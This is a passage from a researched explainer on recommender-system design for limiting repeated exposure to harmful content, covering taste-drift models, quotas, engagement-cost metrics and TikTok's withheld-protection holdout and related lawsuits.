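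In the model, the platform recommends only harmless items, but users can find harmful ones on their own. The model represents the user's taste and each item as lists of numbers, and an item that matches the taste well gets a high score.

1. The platform recommends an item with score s. The user clicks on it with probability s / (s + c), where a larger constant c makes users harder to please.
2. A user who doesn't click chooses from everything that exists, harmful items included, in proportion to the scores. The probability of harm is therefore the chance of not clicking multiplied by the harmful items' share of the total score.
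3. The user's taste moves towards the item they chose:

new taste = β × original taste + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current taste

In the main experiments, β was 0.15, and α was 0.5 for harmless items and 0.25 for harmful ones. After someone watches a harmless film, half of their new taste comes from that film, 15% from their original taste, and 35% from their taste just before watching it.

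Over many rounds these pulls balance and the taste stops moving, at what is called the stationary point. For example, if someone whose original taste for gloomy films is 0 always watches harmless films with a gloom of 1, their taste settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15) = 0.77. Chee and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the size of the numbers, every way of recommending leads to exactly one stationary point, and that software can find it by repeating a simple calculation.

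The platform then maximises

P(click) − λ × P(harm)

with both probabilities measured at the stationary point. The weight λ sets how many clicks the platform would give up to avoid harm.

A simplified version of an example in the paper shows why timing matters. A platform can recommend a melancholy song or a comedy sketch. The song is slightly more appealing at the moment, but it resembles harmful videos the user could find elsewhere.

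| | Melancholy song | Comedy sketch |
|---|---|---|
| P(click) now | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Harmful share of the user's own choices now | 5% | 5% |
| P(harm) now | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |
| P(click) once tastes settle | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmful share of own choices once tastes settle | 50% | 1% |
| P(harm) once tastes settle | 0.100 | 0.002 |

A platform that assumes fixed tastes looks only at the first three rows. In those rows, the song gets more clicks than the sketch and appears to cause slightly less harm, because users who click on it don't go looking for something else. The platform therefore recommends the song however large λ is. Once tastes have settled, the song gets no more clicks than the sketch and leads to 50 times as much harm.

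The paper proves that a fixed penalty has no effect on the best recommendation if the platform treats tastes as fixed. Long-run harm may then be very high, but it is the same as it would be without a penalty. The result doesn't apply to penalties such as RankAid's, because the platform in this model has no harmful items to demote.

Recalculating as tastes change can still leave a platform arbitrarily far from the best policy. Chee and colleagues prove this for a method that chooses the best item for the current taste, works out where the taste will settle, and chooses again. In the example, the platform would start with the song, the user's taste would move towards it, and the song would then look even better.

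Their own algorithm adjusts the probability of each recommendation in small steps, each time estimating the effect on clicks and harm once tastes have settled. No formula gives the settled taste, but the algorithm can calculate how fast it changes from the equation it satisfies. Suppose a small adjustment moves the taste by 0.01 in one round, and half of any movement carries over to the next. The settled taste then moves by 0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02. The algorithm does this calculation for all the numbers that represent a taste at once. It may still miss the best solution, because the problem can have several local peaks.

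### The test on films

Chee and colleagues tested the algorithm, with λ set at 100, on five film genres from the MovieLens ratings, using the 100 most-rated films in each genre and 100 users. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. They call the experiments semi-synthetic because the users' starting tastes came from real ratings but the model simulated their reactions.

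| Method | Science fiction: P(click) | Science fiction: P(harm) | Fantasy: P(click) | Fantasy: P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 0.385 | 0.129 | 0.223 | 0.082 |
| Best for the original taste | 0.749 | 0.054 | 0.603 | 0.040 |
| Repeated recalculation | 0.742 | 0.055 | 0.662 | 0.034 |
| New algorithm | 0.812 | 0.037 | 0.649 | 0.034 |

The paper's largest improvement, 77% in the combined objective for science fiction, is over random recommendations, which no large platform would use. Compared with the best recommendations for the user's original taste, a fairer baseline, the algorithm lowered harm by 15% to 31%, depending on the genre, and increased clicks in all five genres. On fantasy films, however, repeated recalculation did equally well on harm and slightly better on clicks.

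Harm could fall without a loss of clicks because users came to prefer the films the algorithm recommended. A platform that did this would be shaping people's tastes deliberately, and the paper cites other researchers who consider some such shifts manipulative. That objection is weaker if the alternative is a feed that shapes tastes by accident, but a platform should at least tell users what it is doing.

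The algorithm's advantage also shrank when harmful films influenced tastes more strongly relative to harmless ones. Videos about despair may have this stronger influence on people drawn to them, so the method could be least helpful to the people who need it most. Severe violence in a film is also a poor proxy for content about self-harm. The study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any benefit.

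When a platform disperses content, what should replace a removed video depends on the mechanism. Replacing the sixth video about despair with a melancholy song meets the quota but may leave the user's taste unchanged. A platform could test this by checking whether users search for harmful material less often in the weeks after a change.

### Changing the links between videos

In *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to help users leave a harmful cluster. They treated each video as a point with links to the videos recommended beside it. A simulated user follows these links at random, favouring those near the top of the list. A harmful video's segregation score is the average number of steps this user takes to get from it to a neutral video.

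If nine of every ten links from harmful videos lead to other harmful videos, and users pick links at random, they follow ten links on average before reaching a neutral video. Replacing one of those nine links with a neutral one halves this to five.

Finding the best set of replacements is computationally intractable in general, so Fabbri and colleagues make the single most useful replacement, update the scores and repeat. They aim to lower the worst segregation score in the network while keeping the NDCG of every recommendation list at 0.9 or more. Their main data came from YouTube, where they counted videos from several far-right and adjacent political communities as harmful. With ten recommendations per video, the worst score started at about 720 steps. Just 50 replacements cut it by nearly 80%, but a user starting from the worst video would still need about 150 steps to reach a harmless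 one.

The segregation score also doesn't count what a user watches after moving from a harmful video to a neutral one. If harmful and neutral videos alternate, every harmful video has a perfect score of one step, yet half of what the user watches is harmful. Coupette and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and replaced the score with total exposure, which adds up the harm of every video a user watches before closing the app. If users have a 5% chance of stopping after each video, they watch 20 on average, and the alternating sequence exposes them to about ten harmful ones. Requiring a minimum gap of one video between harmful ones has the same weakness. Coupette and colleagues also gave videos harm scores between 0 and 1 instead of labelling them harmful or neutral.

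Their algorithm halved total exposure on YouTube data with 100 replacements. It is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction, but only if the platform sets no minimum for relevance and the network has enough safe videos, meaning videos from which no chain of links leads to anything harmful.

Both methods suit recommendations that appear beside a particular video and are the same for everyone. A personalised feed has no fixed links to replace, because the next video depends on the user as well as on the last video. Fabbri and colleagues list the assumption of fixed recommendations as a limitation of their study. The idea of counting harm over a whole session is easier to apply to feeds than the algorithms are.

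### Learning from whole sequences

Reinforcement learning also works with whole sessions. The system tries different actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward over time, so it can in principle learn that a video that gets many clicks today leads to a worse session tomorrow. *Building healthy recommendation sequences for everyone* (Singh, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to balance a reward for engagement against a measure of harm called health risk.

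A safety constraint on repeated exposure works like a cap on the whole session, with a penalty for harm that increases whenever expected total harm exceeds the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, some users can still be far above it. The system also needs estimates of how harmful sequences of recommendations affect users, but a platform can't ethically get them by testing those sequences on people in crisis. It has to rely on past data or simulations, which may include few such users.

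Chee and colleagues instead wrote an explicit model of how users behave. This makes it easier to see why the system recommends something, but the result depends on how good the model is. Later work on reinforcement learning found the problem described earlier, in which a harmful sequence returns once a fading penalty wears off.

### How limits on repetition fail

A limit applies only to videos that the platform recognises as similar. Little (2025), in *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void*, describes a test by the campaign group Media Matters after TikTok had banned a hashtag associated with extreme thinness. The group opened a new account and searched for phrases about losing weight. Within days, the group says, TikTok was recommending content that promoted eating disorders. The test used a single account that had shown an interest in the subject, so it is weak evidence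 of how common the problem is, but it shows that banning a hashtag does not necessarily stop TikTok from recommending content on the same theme.

Labelling errors can have a disproportionate effect on a quota. Suppose a classifier recognises half of all sad videos and the quota is five a day. Once the user has seen five that it recognises, the highest-scoring videos left are the sad ones it missed. Those may then fill the feed, while the dashboard still shows that the user has seen only five sad videos.

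Narrow categories can also weaken limits on repeated exposure. TikTok has named sadness, breakups and loneliness as separate themes, and a daily quota of five for each would allow 15 gloomy videos a day. A platform can avoid this by weighting each new video by its similarity to those the user has already seen. If a breakup video counts as 0.6 of a sad one, five of them use up three places in the sadness quota. Measuring similarity from the images, sound and words also helps limit videos posted under new hashtags, because the videos usually change less than their labels.

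Themes can also come back after a reset. TikTok's refresh button, which Grover and Wang announced in the same post, gives users a feed like that of a new account. The system learns from what they do next, so a user who still lingers on videos about despair will probably get more of them, as the new accounts did in the experiment by Jamie and colleagues. The refresh also leaves followed accounts unchanged, some of which may post about the same theme.

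A reset should clear the user's inferred preferences but keep the count of what they have recently seen. Otherwise the user gets a full new quota along with the new feed. Under the Commission's guidelines, minors should be able to reset their feeds completely, which could be read as covering the count as well. A count that expires after a week or so and is used only to withhold videos would be easier to defend.

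A fading count resets more slowly. If someone stays off the app for two weeks, a count that halves every day falls almost to zero, but the system's estimate of their tastes may not have changed. If sad videos still had as large a lead as in the bad week above, the feed would open with three of them in a row. A minimum gap between sad videos prevents this with few drawbacks.

Finally, a quota can become the amount a person is usually shown, because an engagement-based ranking fills it whenever the limited videos score highest. Someone drawn to videos about despair would then get five a day, or 1,825 a year, and would keep getting them during recovery until the system learned that their interest had faded, which may take a while. Amy Russell, the woman who recognised her ADHD on TikTok, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that scrolling past the videos didn't seem to reduce them, and that they became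 stranger and less trustworthy as she went on.

Letting unused places carry over would make the quota worse, since a user could get 35 such videos after a week away. A better design combines a daily quota of five with a weekly one of perhaps 15, so that a user who reaches the daily quota three days in a row gets none for the rest of the week. The platform can also lower the quota each time a user skips one of these videos, and set it to zero for a month when they press "not interested".

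## Measuring the cost in accuracy and engagement

Filters, caps and quotas all withhold videos that the ranking model predicted the user would watch, so a platform that adopts one will usually lose some accuracy or engagement. The size of the measured loss depends on which metric the platform uses.

| Possible cost | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the new ranking with what people watched or rated in the past | Treats a harmful video that the user watched as a success |
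| Viewing time | Run a randomised test and compare minutes per user | People may watch longer because they are distressed |
| Users | Count how many are still active months later | Slow, and small effects require very large tests |
| Revenue | Multiply lost ad views by their price | Ignores anything that happens to the user |
| Wanted content | Ask users, or have reviewers check what the system withheld | Users can't miss a video they never knew about |

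The platform's losses and the user's can move in opposite directions. If someone stops staying up late to watch videos about despair, the platform loses viewing time and the user gains sleep. If a filter wrongly hides a recovery story and the user watches football instead, the platform loses nothing, but the user may have lost something important.

### Why NDCG overstates the loss

Researchers often report accuracy because they can measure it without live users. They set aside part of each person's history, produce a ranking without it, and check how high that ranking places the items the person liked. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested RankAid this way and described the drop in NDCG as a loss relative to users' "real preferences". But the ideal ranking in such a test puts a user's favourites first even if they are harmful, so even a safety constraint that works perfectly will lower the score.

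Suppose a user finished a comedy sketch, a recipe video and a video about despair, but skipped a travel clip. Each finished video has a relevance of 1, and the travel clip has a relevance of 0. The last column in the table leaves the video about despair out of both the list and the ideal ranking.

| List | NDCG | NDCG among permitted videos |
|---|---|---|
| Despair, comedy, recipe | 1.00 | 1.00 |
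| Comedy, recipe, travel | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Travel, comedy, recipe | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Filtering out the video about despair lowers accuracy by 23% on the ordinary measure, even though the user still gets every harmless video they wanted, in the best order. Putting the travel clip first is a real mistake and lowers both scores.

Accuracy among permitted videos is useful only alongside a measure of harmful exposure, since the unfiltered list also scores 1.00. It can also hide labelling errors, because if the filter wrongly removed the recipe and the researchers also left it out of the ideal ranking, the score would not reflect the mistake. They should therefore use human labels, not the filter's decisions, to determine which videos are permitted.

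Old data also creates a bias against any new ranking. People mostly chose what to watch from the old system's recommendations, so a replacement item they would have enjoyed counts as an error if they never came across it.

Harmful films filled only 9% of the places in RankAid's ordinary top ten, so counting them as successes probably explains only a small part of its 32% drop in NDCG.

### Trade-off curves

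Methods with the same goal can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compares three ways of re-ranking each user's top 25 items for fairness. In one test, NDCG for the top ten started at 0.496. One method left it unchanged, another lowered it to 0.336, and the third lowered it to 0.189, a loss of 62%. NDCG alone is not enough to tell whether the first method made the rankings fairer without losing accuracy or barely changed them.

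A trade-off curve shows how much accuracy a recommender loses as it reduces harmful exposure. Engineers run the system at many settings, plot accuracy against harmful exposure, and discard any setting that another beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The remaining settings form the Pareto front, along which reducing exposure further always lowers accuracy. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues plotted such a curve for RankAid at maximum vulnerability. Accuracy was highest with both of RankAid's weights at zero and fell steeply from there.

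The shape of the curve helps a platform decide how much harmful exposure to remove. In the four-item example, removing the first half reduced utility by 4.5%, and removing the rest reduced it by nearly 12 more percentage points. Publishing results for only the strictest setting would make the loss from safety constraints look large, while publishing only the mildest would make it look close to zero.

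Costs are easier to compare when all the measures use the same scale. In their YouTube test, Ghasemian and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the video most like the person's next choice ranked above another video. They used the same kind of score for problematic videos and for videos that matched the person's main topics or political leaning. If the only problematic video in a list of five is second, it ranks above three of the other four, so its score is 0.75. Moving it to the bottom lowers its score to 0. If the video most like the person's next choice was third, it moves up to second, and accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

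The measures share a scale but may differ in importance, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to lower the problematic score by 0.1.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

The most detailed field evidence on engagement comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). In July 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen participants.

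A classifier estimated what share of people would call each text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid any text with an estimate above 0.3, usually in under half a second, and closed the gap so the feed looked normal. This removed 6.6% of the content and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Platform | Content hidden | Change in active time per day | Change in ads shown |
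|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4.9% | −1.3 minutes (−9.2%) | −27% |
| Twitter | 7.2% | −0.4 minutes (not statistically significant) | −6% |
| YouTube | 6.3% | −0.6 minutes (−6.8%) | Not measured |

An index combining time spent, posts, reactions, ads and other kinds of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. The researchers estimated the lost ad revenue at about $440 in total, or slightly more than a dollar for each person whose feed they filtered.

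People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. This offset most of the roughly 2.3 minutes they cut from the three filtered platforms. A safety constraint on one app could similarly send a teenager to another app with weaker protection, in which case the first platform would lose engagement with little benefit to the teenager.

The platforms' losses might have been smaller if they had filtered the posts themselves. The extension could only replace a hidden post with the next one in the feed, whereas a platform can search for a good replacement. The platforms' algorithms also kept offering the treated group about as much toxic content as everyone else, because the extension sent them no information about what it had hidden.

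Lower engagement did not necessarily mean that people liked their feeds less. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people wanted more money to keep reading hateful posts than to keep reading similar neutral ones. Profanity did not have this effect. Some toxic posts therefore seem to attract clicks from people who would rather not have seen them, and a platform that counts those clicks as value will overestimate how much value is lost by hiding the posts.

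### When hiding posts makes people feel worse

A later experiment suggests that not all of the lost engagement is of this kind. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, partly during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before and after six weeks of filtering.

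Their symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations on a combined index relative to the control groups, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated 12 weeks after the start. Hiding a similar share of posts at random for some people in the control groups had no such effect, so a disrupted feed does not explain the result.

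The researchers' best explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A rude post can still show what a friend is angry about, and a user who doesn't see it may feel left out. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary users rather than large creators and organisations. The harm was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where feeds are organised around topics.

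Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms label toxic posts and let users choose whether to open them, and that they be more lenient with posts from a user's peers than with those from influencers. They do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. Their result suggests that withholding content can cause users a real loss that neither NDCG nor viewing time would identify.

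### From toxic posts to self-harm content

Both experiments studied hostile text shown to adults on desktop computers, so their results may not hold for videos about self-harm on teenagers' phones. Showing fewer of these videos would probably still reduce viewing time, because people linger on them. The size of the reduction is much less certain. The first extension hid about one item in 15, but mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for the TikTok test accounts that lingered on them, so a limit could change far more of a heavy viewer's feed.

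The effect on mental health may well be the reverse. A teenager learns nothing about their friends from a stranger's video promoting an eating disorder, and in Blackburn and Hogg's experiment such videos made women less satisfied with their bodies. Friends also post about despair, but hiding those posts could leave the user lonelier and the friend without a reply. A cautious platform would first limit recommended posts from strangers, and would add warnings or offers of help to friends' posts unless those posts encourage self-harm.

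No large platform appears to have published a randomised test of how much limiting self-harm content for teenagers reduces engagement. The closest result comes from TikTok's test of a system that predicts complaints. The test covered inappropriate videos in general, and the system reduced reports and dislikes with no sign that users left.

### Short-run and long-run effects

A limit can reduce viewing immediately but increase it later if it makes people less likely to quit. Suppose users watch 420 minutes a week and 4% of them quit each month. A new limit lowers viewing to 400 minutes and the share who quit to 3%.

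| Months after the change | Minutes a week per original user, without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 400 |
| 3 | 372 | 365 |
| 6 | 329 | 333 |
| 12 | 257 | 278 |

A two-week test would show viewing down nearly 5%, but after a year, weekly viewing would be 8% higher than without the limit. Total viewing over the year would be about the same with or without it.

These figures are invented. The long-run effect could also be worse than the short-run one, because users might gradually move to a competitor or creators might stop posting once they lose their audience. Six weeks of hiding toxic posts is too short to tell. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore recommends that platforms continuously exclude some users from design changes for 12 months or more, publish the combined results and have an independent party audit them. For safety features, this means leaving some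 people unprotected for a long time. The Next Web describes a TikTok test that did this for up to a year.

Companies also have reasons to prefer the short-run figure. According to the Institute's experts, platforms reward product teams for quick gains in usage, and investors reward companies that can offer advertisers large audiences. An engineer whose bonus depends on this quarter's viewing time has little reason to propose a limit whose benefits won't appear until next year. The experts want platforms to disclose the measures they use to judge these teams.

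### TikTok's 5% limit

Documents from American lawsuits suggest that TikTok limited how much user time it would give up for some safety features. Chapman and Steinberg report that plaintiffs quote TikTok's head of research and development as saying the company could "accept a 5% drop in stay time" from screen-time tools for groups such as minors and excessive users. Product teams had to check that the tools stayed within this limit, which they called a guardrail, and did not drive many users away. One employee warned that the tools could also reduce advertising revenue.

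Chapman and Steinberg convert a 5% cut in time spent into minutes per day. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than about 242 minutes a day on TikTok, and the cut would save someone at that level 12 minutes. Someone who spent six hours a day would save 18 minutes.

The effects in TikTok's tests were about this size or smaller. A plaintiffs' expert reports a reduction for minors of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that a prompt shown after 60 minutes lowered daily use only from about 108.5 minutes to 107. It also quotes a project manager as writing, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The expert's figures and OPB's may come from different tools or groups of users.

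A guardrail reverses the problem that an exposure cap solves:

- **Exposure cap:** maximise engagement, subject to harmful exposure ≤ B
- **Engagement guardrail:** minimise harm, subject to engagement ≥ 95% of its previous level

Both approaches set a point on the same trade-off curve, but their effects differ when a user is drawn into a rabbit hole. The harmful items' lead in engagement grows, so each reduction in harmful exposure loses more engagement. Under a cap the platform accepts the extra loss, whereas under a guardrail the user gets less protection. If a platform applied a 5% guardrail to each user in the four-item example, the lowest possible harmful exposure would be 0.48 for the ordinary user and 0.75 for the user in a bad week.

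TikTok's reported guardrail applied to time-management tools, not to ranking, so it doesn't show how much engagement the company would give up to limit videos about self-harm. In a separate lawsuit, the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) alleges that TikTok long rejected employees' proposals to make a face-altering filter slightly less prominent for under-16s because the change would have hurt "key growth metrics".

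Plaintiffs chose most of this material to support their case. Chapman and Steinberg note that many of the documents are undated or several years old, and that the defendants say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence. TikTok has defended its record on child safety, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

### Meta's limits on ranking changes

The filings against Meta deal with ranking more directly. *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for American school districts, cites a technical document under which a change to the ranking algorithm could worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for the general population. Meta's expert accepted that it was "intuitively plausible" to read these limits as too little protection for teenagers.

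The difference could have a statistical reason. Teenagers are a smaller group, so chance affects their results more, and a strict threshold would block more harmless changes. Even so, it is better to run larger or longer tests than to accept more harm.

A limit on each change also doesn't limit the total harm. If 100 successive changes each increased harm by the full allowance, harm would rise by 27% for teenagers (1.0024¹⁰⁰ = 1.27) and by 11% for everyone. Meta would need a cap on the cumulative increase as well.

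The brief also describes losses that Meta was unwilling to accept. A witness who had worked on harm from repeated exposure testified that it was "generally pretty difficult to make safety changes that might impact growth", and called this a significant reason the company had not solved the problem. When Meta developed Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, the team planned to disregard any version that noticeably reduced growth, engagement or revenue. Meta launched it as an option that users had to find and switch on, and 0.45% did. A guardrail that allows almost no loss in these metrics tends to select features like this, which don't reduce them because hardly anyone uses the features.

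No court has yet confirmed the plaintiffs' account in this case. The *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, issued after a hearing in January 2026, denied a request by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat to end a Kentucky school district's claims without a trial, but it did not decide whether the claims were true.

### What a narrow limit costs the whole platform

A limit can noticeably change a few people's feeds while barely reducing the platform's total watch time. Suppose a platform has 10 million users who watch an average of 60 minutes a day. It limits sad videos for everyone, but only 2% of users see enough of them to reach the limit. These users watch 90 minutes a day, 30% of it sad videos.

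If the limit blocks two-thirds of the sad videos that affected users watch, it removes 20% of their viewing time. If replacement videos recover half of that time, each affected user watches 10% less, a drop of 9 minutes a day.

| | Affected users | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Minutes a day before the limit | 18 million | 600 million |
| Minutes a day lost | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
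| Share lost | 10% | 0.3% |

The general formula is

total share lost = share of users affected × their viewing relative to the average × share of viewing each loses

which here is 0.02 × 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.3%. At a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that would be $30 million if revenue followed viewing time. A product team would notice, but the company could afford it.

The assumption about replacements may be too optimistic. On Facebook, the browser extension hid 4.9% of content, and viewing time fell by nearly twice that percentage, 9.2%. At the same ratio, affected users would watch 38% less, but total viewing time on the platform would fall by only 1.1%.

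The total loss in accuracy and engagement would be much larger if the limit changed feeds that already contained few sad videos. Promoting cheerful videos to everyone a detector flags would change many such feeds, since most of those people are not in crisis. A quota on sad videos would leave their feeds unchanged until they reached it.

Whether this limit passes a 5% guardrail depends on which users the guardrail covers. The limit would easily pass if measured across all users, but fail if measured only among the people it protects. The platform would then have to weaken it for the 2% who see the most sad videos to save 0.15% of total viewing time.

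## Testing whether the protection works

A platform that has accepted the trade-offs of a limit still has to find out whether the limit protects anyone. The company can run an experiment, withholding the limit from some users and comparing them with the rest. This can show how much difference the limit makes, but it leaves some people unprotected, and companies rarely publish the results. Outsiders can audit the platform, usually by opening test accounts and recording what the feed recommends. An audit doesn't remove protection from any real user, but the auditor can't see what the feed would recommend without the limit.

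### Choosing what to measure

Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that limits on repetition should be judged by how often, and for how long, users receive successive recommendations that are harmful because they repeat. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment for the EU instead rates "online engagement risks" as medium-high before the company's safeguards and medium after them. The rating combines repetitive content, extended use and social comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the risk TikTok attributes to repetition.

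TikTok bases the lower rating partly on removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion, which replaces some of the similar videos in a feed, applies to videos that break no rules, so the number of removals would be much the same whether or not dispersion worked.

A platform can keep a feature for years without measuring its effect. TikTok's "break" videos urge people to stop scrolling. OPB quotes an executive who called them "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

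A better test of dispersion would count the sensitive videos each user sees in a week and record the longest unbroken run of them. It should also count the ones users find by searching. The company should choose its measures before the test starts. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a team under pressure will be tempted to report that one.

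### Why companies use holdouts

Comparing viewing before and after a launch can mislead. If a platform introduces a limit in May, teenagers' viewing will change in June anyway because the holidays start. Comparing people who switch a protection on with people who don't is worse. Suppose users who press a reset button see 40 sad videos a week beforehand and 30 afterwards, while everyone else sees 10 throughout. The button helped, but this comparison would make it look harmful, because the people who pressed it still see three times as many sad videos as everyone else.

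To test a limit, the platform randomly assigns some users to a holdout group that doesn't get it. Holidays, moods and trends affect both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance comes from the limit. Engineers often call this a backtest when everyone else already has the limit.

A holdout can still understate a limit's effect. If the limit shrinks the audience for videos about despair across the platform, creators may post fewer of them, and users in the holdout will then see fewer too.

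### TikTok's holdout

TikTok withheld new limits on repetitive themes from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people at the time, for up to a year. It did not mention this when it announced the test in December 2021. Bloomberg disclosed it in August 2026 from a confidential company document, and The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* summarises the disclosure.

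The reasons for the decision were partly commercial. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document as calling it "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

One person in the holdout was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. TikTok randomly selected his account on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. TikTok wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. It states that the company's protections against filter bubbles (feeds that narrow to one kind of content) "did not take effect on this user by design".

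TikTok's reviewers went through the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rules, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes these as rules on the normalisation of suicide and self-harm. He therefore viewed about 390 permitted videos a day on such themes, and roughly 50 a day that broke the rules.

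The holdout explains only part of this. Dispersion is meant for permitted videos, so its absence helps explain the 390. The other 50 got past moderation, and many probably would have in either group, though a more varied feed might have contained fewer of them.

The figures also can't show that the protection would have saved him. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a critical commentary, concedes that users with the newer system probably saw depressive material too, but how much less they saw is not public.

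TikTok expressed sympathy for bereaved families and told Bloomberg it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". It said the test was routine and that it had since refined its testing. A former trust and safety team leader, who worked at TikTok during the test but did not know about it, told Bloomberg that the holdout was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide. According to The Next Web, TikTok did not address those points directly.

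TikTok's own document had reached a similar view on size. It recommended holding back less than 1% of users, for seven days instead of up to a year, and noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. (That implies 180 million US users, more than the 150 million behind the estimate of 15 million. The two figures may refer to different dates.)

Chase Nasca's parents sued TikTok in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the family's appeal is pending.

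### What nobody outside TikTok knows

In a US Senate (2026) letter dated 19 August, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal gave TikTok until 1 September to answer 13 questions. Their questions are a good guide to what is missing from the public account:

- when the experiment began and ended, and how many minors of each age were in it;
- whether TikTok assessed the risk to them beforehand, and who approved the decision;
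- which measures of engagement and revenue it tracked;
- what it learned about whether the protections reduced repeated exposure;
- whether it still withholds protections from minors in order to measure the effect on its business.

Carville reports that TikTok did not respond to a request for comment on the letter.

For anyone designing a ranking, the most important missing information is the holdout's results. The holdout included 15 million people, so TikTok could have measured the benefit of dispersion more precisely than any outside study will. Other platforms and regulators could use that measurement if it exists. If TikTok measured only engagement, it withheld the protection from millions of people without learning whether it worked.

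### How large a holdout needs to be

Suppose half of a platform's users open the app on a given day. In a random group of n users, the share who do so varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.5/√n. The protected group is so much larger that its own error barely matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

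smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × 0.5/√n ≈ √(2/n)

| Size of holdout | Smallest detectable difference in daily use | Equivalent on a platform with 150 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0.04 percentage points | 55,000 daily users |
| 1.5 million | 0.12 points | 170,000 |
| 150,000 | 0.37 points | 550,000 |
| 15,000 | 1.15 points | 1.7 million |

Making the holdout ten times smaller makes the test only about three times less precise. Leaving another 13.5 million people unprotected let TikTok detect a change as small as 55,000 daily users instead of 170,000. That extra precision might matter to investors, but it doesn't help show whether the protection works.

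Testing the protection itself can take far fewer people, because a limit that works should make a large difference to what heavy viewers see. Suppose 2% of unprotected users see more than five sad videos a day, and a limit halves that share. The same method gives

n ≈ 2.8² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 1,540

so a holdout about one ten-thousandth the size of TikTok's would be enough.

A holdout test is indefensible for an outcome as rare and serious as suicide. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 dies by suicide each year and a protection would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Detecting this effect would require withholding the protection from about 7.8 million people for a year, and about 78 of them would die because they lacked it. Platforms therefore have to judge limits by exposure and milder signs of distress, and accept weaker evidence for the link between those measures and deaths.

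### When withholding a protection is defensible

The best argument for holdouts is that protections can fail or backfire. In the 2026 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the seemingly harmless step of hiding toxic posts worsened people's symptoms of anxiety and depression. Without a control group, the researchers would have had trouble distinguishing this effect from the stress of an election. A platform that gives every new safety feature to everyone at once may never discover which ones do harm.

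Medical researchers face the same problem and generally allow random assignment only under equipoise, which means that informed experts are unsure which treatment is better. They also ask for consent and have independent people monitor the results. TikTok built the dispersion feature because it thought repetition might do harm, and it was confident enough to give the feature to 90% of users. It could still argue that nobody knew in early 2022 whether dispersion helped, and that people in the holdout were no worse off than every user had been a few months earlier. But uncertainty about the effect on daily use is not equipoise, because it gives no reason to think the unprotected group might be better off.

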